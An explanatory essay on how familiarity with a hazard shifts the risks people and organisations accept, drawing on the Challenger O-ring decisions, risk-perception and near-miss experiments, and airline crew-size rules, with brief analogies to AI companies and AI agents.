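# How familiarity with AI changes the risks that societies and companies accept

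## What acceptable risk is, and how the Space Shuttle's flaw came to be accepted

Acceptable risk is the level of risk at which a person, company or regulator is willing to go ahead with an activity. This level can change over time. People and organisations that have lived with a hazard for years without a disaster tend to treat it more casually than they did at first. Sometimes this is justified because they have learned how the hazard behaves, but sometimes they have only become used to it.

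The companies that build the most capable AI systems write many of their own safety limits and can rewrite them. Meanwhile, the people who use those systems are getting used to machines that seemed strange a few years ago. It is hard to tell, while this is still happening, whether people accept a risk because they understand it better or because they are used to it. It is easier to tell with an older technology whose records investigators examined after an accident, and few such records have been studied more closely than those of the American Space Shuttle.

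### Hazard, estimate, acceptance

In *Risk*, a guide to public disputes over dangerous technologies, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff defines a hazard as any activity or technology that produces a risk. Suppose a company releases a kind of AI model that it would have held back two years earlier. The hazard may have shrunk because engineers built better safeguards. The company's estimate of the hazard may have fallen, either because tests found less danger than people had feared or because nobody tested thoroughly. Or neither may have changed, and the company now accepts a risk it used to refuse. All three cases look the same from outside because the company releases the model in each.

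A risk threshold is a stated limit, in numbers or words, beyond which an activity must stop or gain new safeguards. People often disagree about how to set one. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, describes disputes over where to put terminals for liquefied natural gas. Some analysts called a site acceptable if the probability of a catastrophe fell below a critical level, while others focused on the worst case and paid little attention to its probability. People also disagreed about whether anyone could or should name an acceptable level at all. Setting a threshold also involves weighing costs and benefits. About 75,000 Americans a year were touching the moving blades of power mowers, and a proposed safety standard would have added $35 to the price of each mower, which the makers thought too much. The number of injuries alone can't settle whether that price is too high, and Fischhoff observes that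 few such controversies are only about the size of the risk.

Familiarity can change which risks people accept in several ways. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that repeats without consequence, as when people stop getting up for a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they make toast. Domestication is the process by which a new technology becomes part of daily routines until people no longer notice it as new, as happened with the lift and the microwave oven. Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which an organisation repeatedly departs from a safety standard without disaster and comes to accept the departure as the standard. Vaughan drew the idea from the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986.

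### A seal that was never meant to burn

The Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. At each joint between cases, putty and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept the burning gas inside. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, let alone burn them. The original limit on erosion was therefore zero. A 1977 NASA rule also required the Shuttle's systems, with a few exceptions, to survive one failure and still end the mission safely, and the backup ring was there to meet that requirement.

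Doubts about the joint arose before the Shuttle's first flight. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch, which reduced the squeeze on the rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In January 1979 he drafted a memo objecting to Thiokol's position in even stronger terms, to which the Commission could find no reply.

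On the second flight, in November 1981, a primary ring a little over a quarter of an inch thick eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. NASA never found deeper damage to a primary ring in this kind of joint on any booster it recovered. Nobody reported the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight, and nobody at Marshall entered it in the centre's problem-tracking system.

During 1982 new tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the backup ring might not seal once pressure built up in the motor, as Ray had argued since 1977. In December they removed the "R", for redundancy, from the joint's classification. The joint was now classified as one where a single leak could destroy the vehicle and its crew. The 1977 rule did not allow that, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that the waiver was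 meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this and remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

A flight in February 1984 caused erosion in two joints, and the engineers then set a numerical limit on how much they would accept. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could hold pressure after losing 0.095 inches. With that margin of roughly five per cent, NASA approved the next flight, accepting that gas might reach the rings again. In a little over two years, the limit had gone from no erosion to some erosion, as long as it stayed within what a damaged ring had survived in the laboratory.

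Meanwhile, a safety check was helping to make the hazard worse. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks by blowing air into them. From early 1984 they used 200 pounds per square inch on the joints between cases, where they had mostly used 50 or 100. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, and the holes focused hot gas on the rubber. One of the first nine flights had shown damage in these joints, compared with more than half of the flights after the change. Thiokol and NASA knew of this side effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be certain the leak test worked.

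The coldest launch so far took place in January 1985, with the rings at 53°F (12°C). Soot got past the primary ring in four joints, two between cases and two at the nozzles, and for the first time a backup ring showed the effects of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." An 18-page analysis had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review. The chart left out temperature and justified the risk partly by redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped relying on more than two years earlier.

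On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup behind it eroded too. The maximum erosion predicted by the model had been 0.090 inches, or 0.070 in a newer version. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row before *Challenger*'s last flight. His superiors in Houston and Washington apparently did not know that the constraint existed. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem while a task force was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who had argued for closure in a memo to Thiokol's project director, later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. According to Mulloy, they did so in error.

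One member of the Commission told Mulloy that NASA had raised its limit on acceptable damage as the damage grew, and that when erosion exceeded the predicted maximum, NASA had waived the limit and flown. Mulloy asked whether this was about the ring that never sealed. When told that it was, he agreed.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In bench tests the previous year, Thiokol's engineers in Utah had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then drawn the plates apart to imitate how the joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers ended the test. A real joint has well under a second to seal. On a telephone conference that evening, the engineers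 recommended against launching with rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience.

Marshall's managers disliked Thiokol's reading of the data. George Hardy, the centre's deputy director of science and engineering, later told the Commission that he had been "somewhat appalled" by it, though he also told the conference that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind a ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer on the seal task force, could not quantify the danger when the others pressed him to.

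Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the argument again using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol went back on the line and recommended a launch.

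Ordinarily a contractor had to satisfy NASA that a flight was safe. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the contractor could not. Lund did not notice the reversal until several days later. It probably decided the matter, because when data are thin neither side can prove its case, and the side with the burden of proof loses.

The data were limited, but they contained more information than anyone on the call found. The participants compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, where there was no pattern. The Commission compared all the flights. Rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

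*Challenger* lifted off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. Hot gas destroyed the seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster, and the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates from within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

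The safety officer for the launch range had looked at past flights instead. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs. With great care, he thought, a rate slightly better than 1 in 100 was possible, but 1 in 1,000 was out of reach. The engineers disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000 and those at Marshall 1 in 300, while management again estimated 1 in 100,000. Over its whole career, the Shuttle fleet lost two vehicles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68. At the managers' rate, the chance of two losses in so few flights would be about one in a million.

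Feynman was scathing about officials who treated damage as reassurance. Gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which one failed in tests, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed to carry. The crack means that the design has failed and that there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

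Feynman found that standards had also slipped for the main engines. The original rule let a part fly for half the time that two samples had run without failure. Then turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that time the limit for blades. Later the argument was that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one. Feynman saw no such slackening in the flight software, where a separate group tested every change as a suspicious customer would. But managers had started to suggest cutting those tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

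### Mistake or gamble

Feynman left open whether the managers believed their own figure. He thought they may have been trying to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had hardly been speaking to their engineers.

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the Commission's report at first seemed to her to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind." A decade after the accident, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake that involved no misconduct. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she calls the view she had abandoned the amoral calculator model, in which decision-makers break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose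 by doing so.

In her account, engineers met an anomaly, tested it, judged it tolerable and wrote down why. The next reviewers started from that judgement, so they only had to accept an anomaly slightly worse than the last, and nobody had to weigh seven lives against a schedule. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and stress that the process doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

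The rival view has official backing from the Commission, which concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer." According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The philosopher Robert Allinson attacks Vaughan's book in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*. He reads it as portraying the launch as business as usual, with administrators following bureaucratic habit towards an inevitable accident, and he rejects that account.

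The dispute is over whether the managers accepted more danger or estimated it to be lower. In the first account they gambled, knowing the danger and accepting more of it. Vaughan argues instead that their estimate of the danger fell flight by flight, without good evidence, so they thought they were accepting no more than before. For the years up to 1985, the documents fit Vaughan's account better. Thiokol's engineers, as well as its managers, signed off on eroded rings. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, and on the night before the launch the engineers objected that it would fall outside past experience. It is also hard to see what a manager would have gained by launching a booster he expected to explode.

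On the night before the launch, however, engineers warned specifically against launching, NASA showed its displeasure, and four managers overruled the engineers after one of the four was told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Allinson has a point that the disaster was hardly inevitable, since several people in the room tried to prevent it. Still, the managers were easy to push because four years of flights in which the rings survived had left them with little fear of a failure. This matters for remedies, because penalties may deter someone who knows they are gambling, but they do much less to deter someone who sincerely believes the system is safe.

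NASA redesigned the joint, but the same pattern recurred in a different part of the Shuttle. In early 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and, according to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, opened a breach in the heat protection of the left wing. The Shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. Shed foam violated the design requirements, as burnt O-rings had, yet it came off on almost every flight, by the count in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how managers came to treat the foam strikes as a maintenance issue to be handled in preparing the vehicle for its next flight. It judged that the organisation tolerated the strikes without sufficient engineering justification.

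### What a clean record proves

Mulloy's 24 successful flights sound like strong evidence, and it is worth working out how strong. Let *p* be the chance of disaster on any one flight, and suppose that it stays the same from flight to flight and that one flight does not affect the next. The chance of *n* flights in a row without disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became a surprise, something that would happen only 5% of the time:

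(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* uses without failure. For 24 flights, the shortcut gives 12.5% and the exact equation gives 11.7%. The record that Mulloy cited therefore ruled out only failure rates above roughly 12%, or about one flight in eight. The 87 safe flights between the two accidents would have lowered the bound to about 3.4%. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 this way, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without failure, which would have taken about 33,000 years at the 1985 pace of nine flights a year.

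A run of 24 safe flights was likely under both the engineers' and the managers' estimates of the risk, so it did little to show which was right. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the run had a 79% chance of happening. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%.

Even the 12% is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that all uses are alike. Over those 24 flights, NASA changed the putty, introduced a lighter booster case and raised the pressure of the leak test. No Shuttle had ever flown with its joints at 31°F, so for launches that cold *n* was zero and the formula put no limit on the chance of failure. The same caution applies to an AI company that replaces its model every few months. A year without incident on the old model is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike and people use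 them alike, which is usually uncertain.

Counting only disasters also ignores most of the evidence in a record. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the ring's failure to seal in April 1985. Feynman argued that if a system's risk is not tiny, its flights will show troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of trials, and engineers can estimate the risk from those. The Shuttle's burnt seals were troubles of this kind, so its record looked clean only to people who had decided that such damage was normal.

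### Learning and drift

Some of this could reasonably be called learning. Thiokol's tests showed that a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it could still seal. A related rocket, the Titan, had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. After the bad ring of April 1985, engineers found a plausible cause, a leak test too weak to reveal a faulty seal behind the putty, and strengthened the test. Engineers also learned from experience with the shuttle's main engines, tracking down one fault after another. By Feynman's count, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second.

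The O-ring decisions were flawed because tests showing that a ring could survive damage loosened the limit, while evidence of danger never tightened it for long. The 1977 bench test, the loss of the backup, the ring whose damage contradicted the model and the rubber that didn't spring back in the cold were all reasons for a stricter limit, but any tightening was soon waived. The reassuring tests measured how much rubber a joint could safely lose, but nobody could explain why some flights lost rubber and others lost none, which was the main gap in knowledge.

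Learning is a change to a limit that follows new evidence about the hazard or the safeguards. Drift is a loosening of a limit without new evidence that the activity is safer. A society may also openly decide that a larger benefit is worth a larger risk, but that decision gives no reason to think the risk has fallen. To tell learning from drift in a particular case, one has to ask what the limit was, who changed it and when, what evidence came with the change, and what happened next. The timing is usually the most informative. It is a sign of learning if a limit changes after a safety finding and a worse finding would have moved it the other way. It is drift if people loosen the limit because a deadline is close, a rival has gone ahead, or another year has passed without an accident, even if they are honest and no accident follows.

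## Experiments on how repeated exposure changes the sense of danger

NASA's records show managers accepting more and more damage to the O-rings, but they don't show how dangerous the joint felt to those managers after each safe landing. Psychologists can get closer to measuring that feeling by giving one group of people an experience, withholding it from another, and comparing what the two groups choose. Their research grew out of an engineer's attempt to work out, without asking people, how much risk they accept.

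### Starr's accident statistics

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a society's accident records show which risks it accepts. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit per person for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, and he compared miners' wages with their accident rates. Otway and Cohen (1975) quote his main results in *Revealed Preferences*. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to grow roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other risks.

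When Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data, the simple pattern he had reported disappeared. For voluntary activities, risk grew as the 1.8 power of the benefit. The line for involuntary risks was fitted to four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to plot. Without that point, the best fit was about the sixth power. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, while an equally defensible method gave about $100. He had also noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, but incomes roughly quadrupled over the same period, so more people may have travelled by car because they could afford one.

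Starr's method also can't detect the effect of familiarity. It treats any risk people tolerate as acceptable, so it doesn't distinguish a death rate they weighed and chose from one they merely got used to.

### Asking about thirty hazards

In 1978, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations and skiing. Some participants rated the risk of each one and others rated its benefit to society. Everyone then judged whether the present risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Dividing the risk rating by that number gives the acceptable level of risk. If people rate the risk of cars at 50 and want cars to be eight times safer, their acceptable level is about 6.

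The participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or many together
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
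- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions. They found two, unknown risk and dread risk. Hazards scored high on unknown risk if they were new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. They scored high on dread risk if people felt a gut-level fear of them and expected a mishap to be fatal.

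Judged risk had almost no correlation with the newness of a hazard (0.05), but its correlation with dread was 0.64.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. People ranked the risks in nearly the same order as before, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two surveys, but were much more accepting of them. In 1978, half of all judgements were that an activity should be safer, and 40% were that its risk was acceptable. In 2013, the figures were 26% and 66%.

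Habituation could explain this, but so could a fall in the risks themselves. American gun deaths had fallen from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011, the smoking rate had nearly halved, and flying had become safer. The two samples also differed. The League's members, whom the original researchers described as liberal and environmentally minded, may have demanded more safety than most people did. Fox-Glassman and Weber think that lower risks and greater familiarity both contributed, but their data can't separate the two.

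People became used to the idea of nuclear power but still dreaded it. In 1978 it stood out from the other hazards on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but its risk rating was still the second highest, after handguns.

Familiarity may have two parts with opposite effects, since people judged older hazards less risky but better-understood ones more risky. In the 2013 data, after allowing for the other characteristics, judged risk was about 14 points higher for each step towards "new" on a seven-point scale, and about 17 points higher for each step towards exposed people knowing the risk precisely. These estimates are shaky because Fox-Glassman and Weber fitted nine overlapping characteristics to only 30 hazards.

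### Learning the odds by trying

A survey can't show how living with a hazard changes people's behaviour. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tried to show this with small gambles in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The other half could press each of two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press, before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

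In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

The students had typically pressed each button about seven times. The chance of missing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so many had rarely or never seen the large loss. All 12 students who saw it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The second half of a student's presses also predicted final choices better than the first half did (75% compared with 59%). A rare loss is unlikely to be recent, so giving more weight to recent presses would also make people discount it.

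The effect is stronger for rarer events. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes the wrong file in 1 of every 100 tasks, at random. The chance that a user sees no such mistake in 20 tasks is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Suppose an AI system makes a deletion in 1% of its tasks. If 100 people each give it 20 tasks, about 82 will see no deletions, 16 or 17 will see one, and one or two will see more. Those who see exactly one will observe a failure rate of 5%, five times the true figure. The group's average is right, but most of its members see no failures. A user would need 69 tasks to have an even chance of seeing at least one deletion, and about 300 to have a 95% chance.

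Researchers dispute whether this is a bias. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the 2004 data and ran a similar experiment in which 46 students also estimated the odds they had seen. Their estimates were very accurate, with a median correlation of 0.97 between the frequencies they saw and those they reported. Given what they had seen, the students chose much as people do when they read the odds. Fox and Hadar concluded that the effect came almost entirely from short samples that happened to leave out the rare event. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the effect reversed once they controlled for sampling.

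*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, choices consistent with underweighting rare events were 9.7 percentage points more common among people who sampled outcomes than among people who read the odds. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly vanished when both were risky. Short samples were the largest cause, and in 36% of trials people never saw at least one possible outcome. Some gap remained even when the researchers had almost eliminated sampling error, so Fox and Hadar's explanation probably accounts for most of the effect but not all of it.

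If people mostly read their own short records correctly, telling them to be more careful will do little, but a company or regulator may help a lot by showing them everyone's record. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of bad drivers who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without a crash, and take this as proof of their skill. Such a driver remembers his trips correctly, but they are far too few to show the risk of something as rare as a crash. An insurer with a million customers sees the crashes that he doesn't. Likewise, if the company behind the imaginary AI agent looked for deletions, it would see thousands, while most of its users saw none.

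People can also change their minds quickly within a single experiment. When asked to choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to start with the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they come to prefer the gamble, even though they read the odds at the start.

The gambles in these experiments involve very little money. In the 2004 experiment a point was worth two cents, so the worst loss was 64 cents. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski, 2023) cites studies that have applied the method to terrorist attacks, law enforcement and pandemics, but nobody can ethically expose volunteers to a real chance of catastrophe. The main argument for applying these results to large hazards is the arithmetic of short samples, which doesn't depend on the stakes.

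### When a disaster almost happens

In button-pressing experiments, each press either produces a loss or doesn't. Real hazards also produce near misses, and people can reasonably disagree about what these mean. A near miss is partly good news if a backup system worked as designed, but it is a warning if luck prevented the harm.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

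In another experiment, all participants saw the same data on failures, and one group also read about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and explain the result by saying that the near misses lowered the felt risk.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found the same pattern in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Their abstract, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, attributes the effect to people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions. The O-ring that failed to seal in April 1985 could be seen either way. Mulloy seems to have treated it as a disaster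 that almost happened when he placed a constraint on launches, and as one that did not occur when he later waived the constraint.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop near misses from making people less cautious. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes if they had been through a near miss. Some people may be more prone to this than others. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used answers from 298 people to build a questionnaire that measures whether someone tends to read near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. A company could apply this without testing its staff by describing in each incident report how the harm would have happened with worse luck.

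### Warnings that people stop seeing

A warning can also lose its effect before people have weighed the danger. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed people computer security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the regions that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell much less for warnings that looked different each time.

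*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, followed people's responses to security warnings over a five-day working week, because a single scanner session does not reflect working life. The researchers used brain imaging and eye tracking together. Attention to the warnings declined across the week but partly recovered between days. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and received warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed. Compliance fell more slowly among those whose warnings varied in appearance, and was still high at the end.

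Varying the look of warnings therefore holds users' attention for at least three weeks, but it doesn't make the warnings more accurate. If 999 of every 1,000 warnings are false alarms, a user who ignores them has correctly learned that they are almost always wrong, and a new colour or layout only hides that for a while. Sending fewer false alarms would be better. A user who has decided that the danger is small also differs from one who clicks through without reading, because the second hasn't made a decision at all. A log that records only "user approved" doesn't show which of these happened.

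### A lower estimate or a greater tolerance

Fox-Glassman and Weber set out a simple model of risk-taking that Weber had developed with other colleagues:

willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk.

Here *b* is the weight a person gives to danger. Suppose someone puts the benefit of an activity at 50 and its risk at 60, and *b* is 1. The result is −10, so they refuse. They would go ahead if their estimate of the risk fell to 45, if the benefit rose to 65, or if *b* fell to 0.75, since each change alone gives +5.

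Most of these experiments concern perceived risk. The students who pressed buttons and never encountered the large loss had reason to think the gamble was safer than it was, and the people who read about near misses felt safer. Neither result shows a fall in *b*, which would mean that people came to care less about a danger they still recognised.

The 2013 survey has better evidence of tolerance. People gave handguns the highest risk rating, 77, yet on average they wanted almost no change in that risk. They rated cars at only 50 and wanted them to be five to eight times safer. The average for handguns may well hide fierce disagreement, but the pattern was general. In 1978, people wanted larger risk reductions for activities they thought more dangerous, but by 2013 that link had almost disappeared. Better-known hazards also had both higher risk ratings and higher acceptable levels, which suggests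 that people tolerate familiar dangers without thinking them harmless. Part of this is arithmetic, since the acceptable level is calculated from the risk rating. The result also compares different hazards, so it is weak evidence of how one person's view of one hazard changes over the years. To measure that change, researchers would have to ask the same people about both the danger and their tolerance of it, before and after long use.

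Exposure can also make people more afraid. In these experiments, the sense of danger fell after contact with a hazard that did no harm and rose after contact with the harm itself, as it did for the students who saw the 32-point loss. Merely talking about a hazard can also increase fear. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers in genetic engineering raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape, and soon regretted it as the public debate filled with increasingly frightening scenarios.

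The fear that follows a disaster seldom lasts. People buy much more earthquake insurance after a quake, then steadily less as memories fade. Fear also doesn't always lead people to prepare for the right thing. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people living on flood plains treated the last flood as the worst they had to worry about and had trouble imagining one that had never happened.

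## Autopilots in airliners

The volunteers in those experiments relied only on their own short records, whereas aviation regulators pool records from millions of flights and state many of their limits as numbers. This makes it easier to check whether regulators changed a limit because the evidence improved or because people stopped worrying.

An autopilot holds an aircraft on a set course, height or speed without a pilot's hands on the controls. The American inventor Lawrence Sperry showed one to a crowd near Paris in 1914, flying past with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on the wing. In 1965 a British airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. Autopilots now do most of the flying on nearly every airline flight, and few passengers think about them.

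### From three in the cockpit to two

A long-range airliner of the 1940s could have five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment eliminated the jobs of navigator and radio operator. The flight engineer's job, looking after the engines, fuel and electrical systems, lasted longer. American rules required a third crew member on aircraft heavier than 80,000 pounds until the mid-1960s, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload.

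Two-pilot jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 soon became common. In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new, larger DC-9, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, wanted three. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reports that an agreement to set up a presidential task force on the matter averted a walkout.

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes ten days of public hearings, dozens of flights in cockpits and a new analysis of 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. The task force, which had 120 days for its work, counted an accident as crew-related if investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

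| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, and these probably had little to do with the number of people in the cockpit. The last row favours three-person cockpit crews. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports, however long the flight.

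Both sides had made choices that helped their case. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's own criteria for excluding irrelevant accidents, it dropped 50 that the FAA had kept, and the advantage disappeared. The union had included turboprops, which had more crew-related accidents than jets, in the two-person group.

Some evidence favoured a third crew member. In confidential reports that pilots sent to NASA, crews of two seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often than crews of three. When crews of three saw another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member spotted it first in 37% of cases. The task force gave this evidence little weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified, and did not record crew size directly.

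The task force concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe", which is slightly stronger than its data supported. The data showed no reliable difference, and a small disadvantage could have gone undetected. But the evidence was of the right kind. Two-person crews had already made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, and the task force's analysts came largely from NASA and the Air Force, which had no stake in the answer.

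McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots used to flying in crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while those used to crews of two tended to see no difference. Familiarity shaped judgement on both sides, so asking experienced pilots could not settle the question.

The task force thought that two pilots could also safely fly the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. It also asked the FAA for tougher certification, including more airline pilots on the certification teams and tests of several simultaneous failures. By 1989 even a new version of the 747 had a crew of two. Fatal accident rates kept falling for decades, but engines, training and collision warnings also improved so much that nobody can say what effect crew size had.

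### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

With no flight engineer to nurse the equipment, more depends on how often it fails. For any single failure that would probably destroy an airliner, the limit is one per billion flight hours. The reasoning behind it starts from old accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, a piece of European guidance for aircraft manufacturers, attributes about a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems and argues that new designs should do no worse:

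1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per hour.

That is the allowance for all the systems together, and nobody could check a design against it until engineers had analysed every system. To give each team a target of its own, the guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each bring it down:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.
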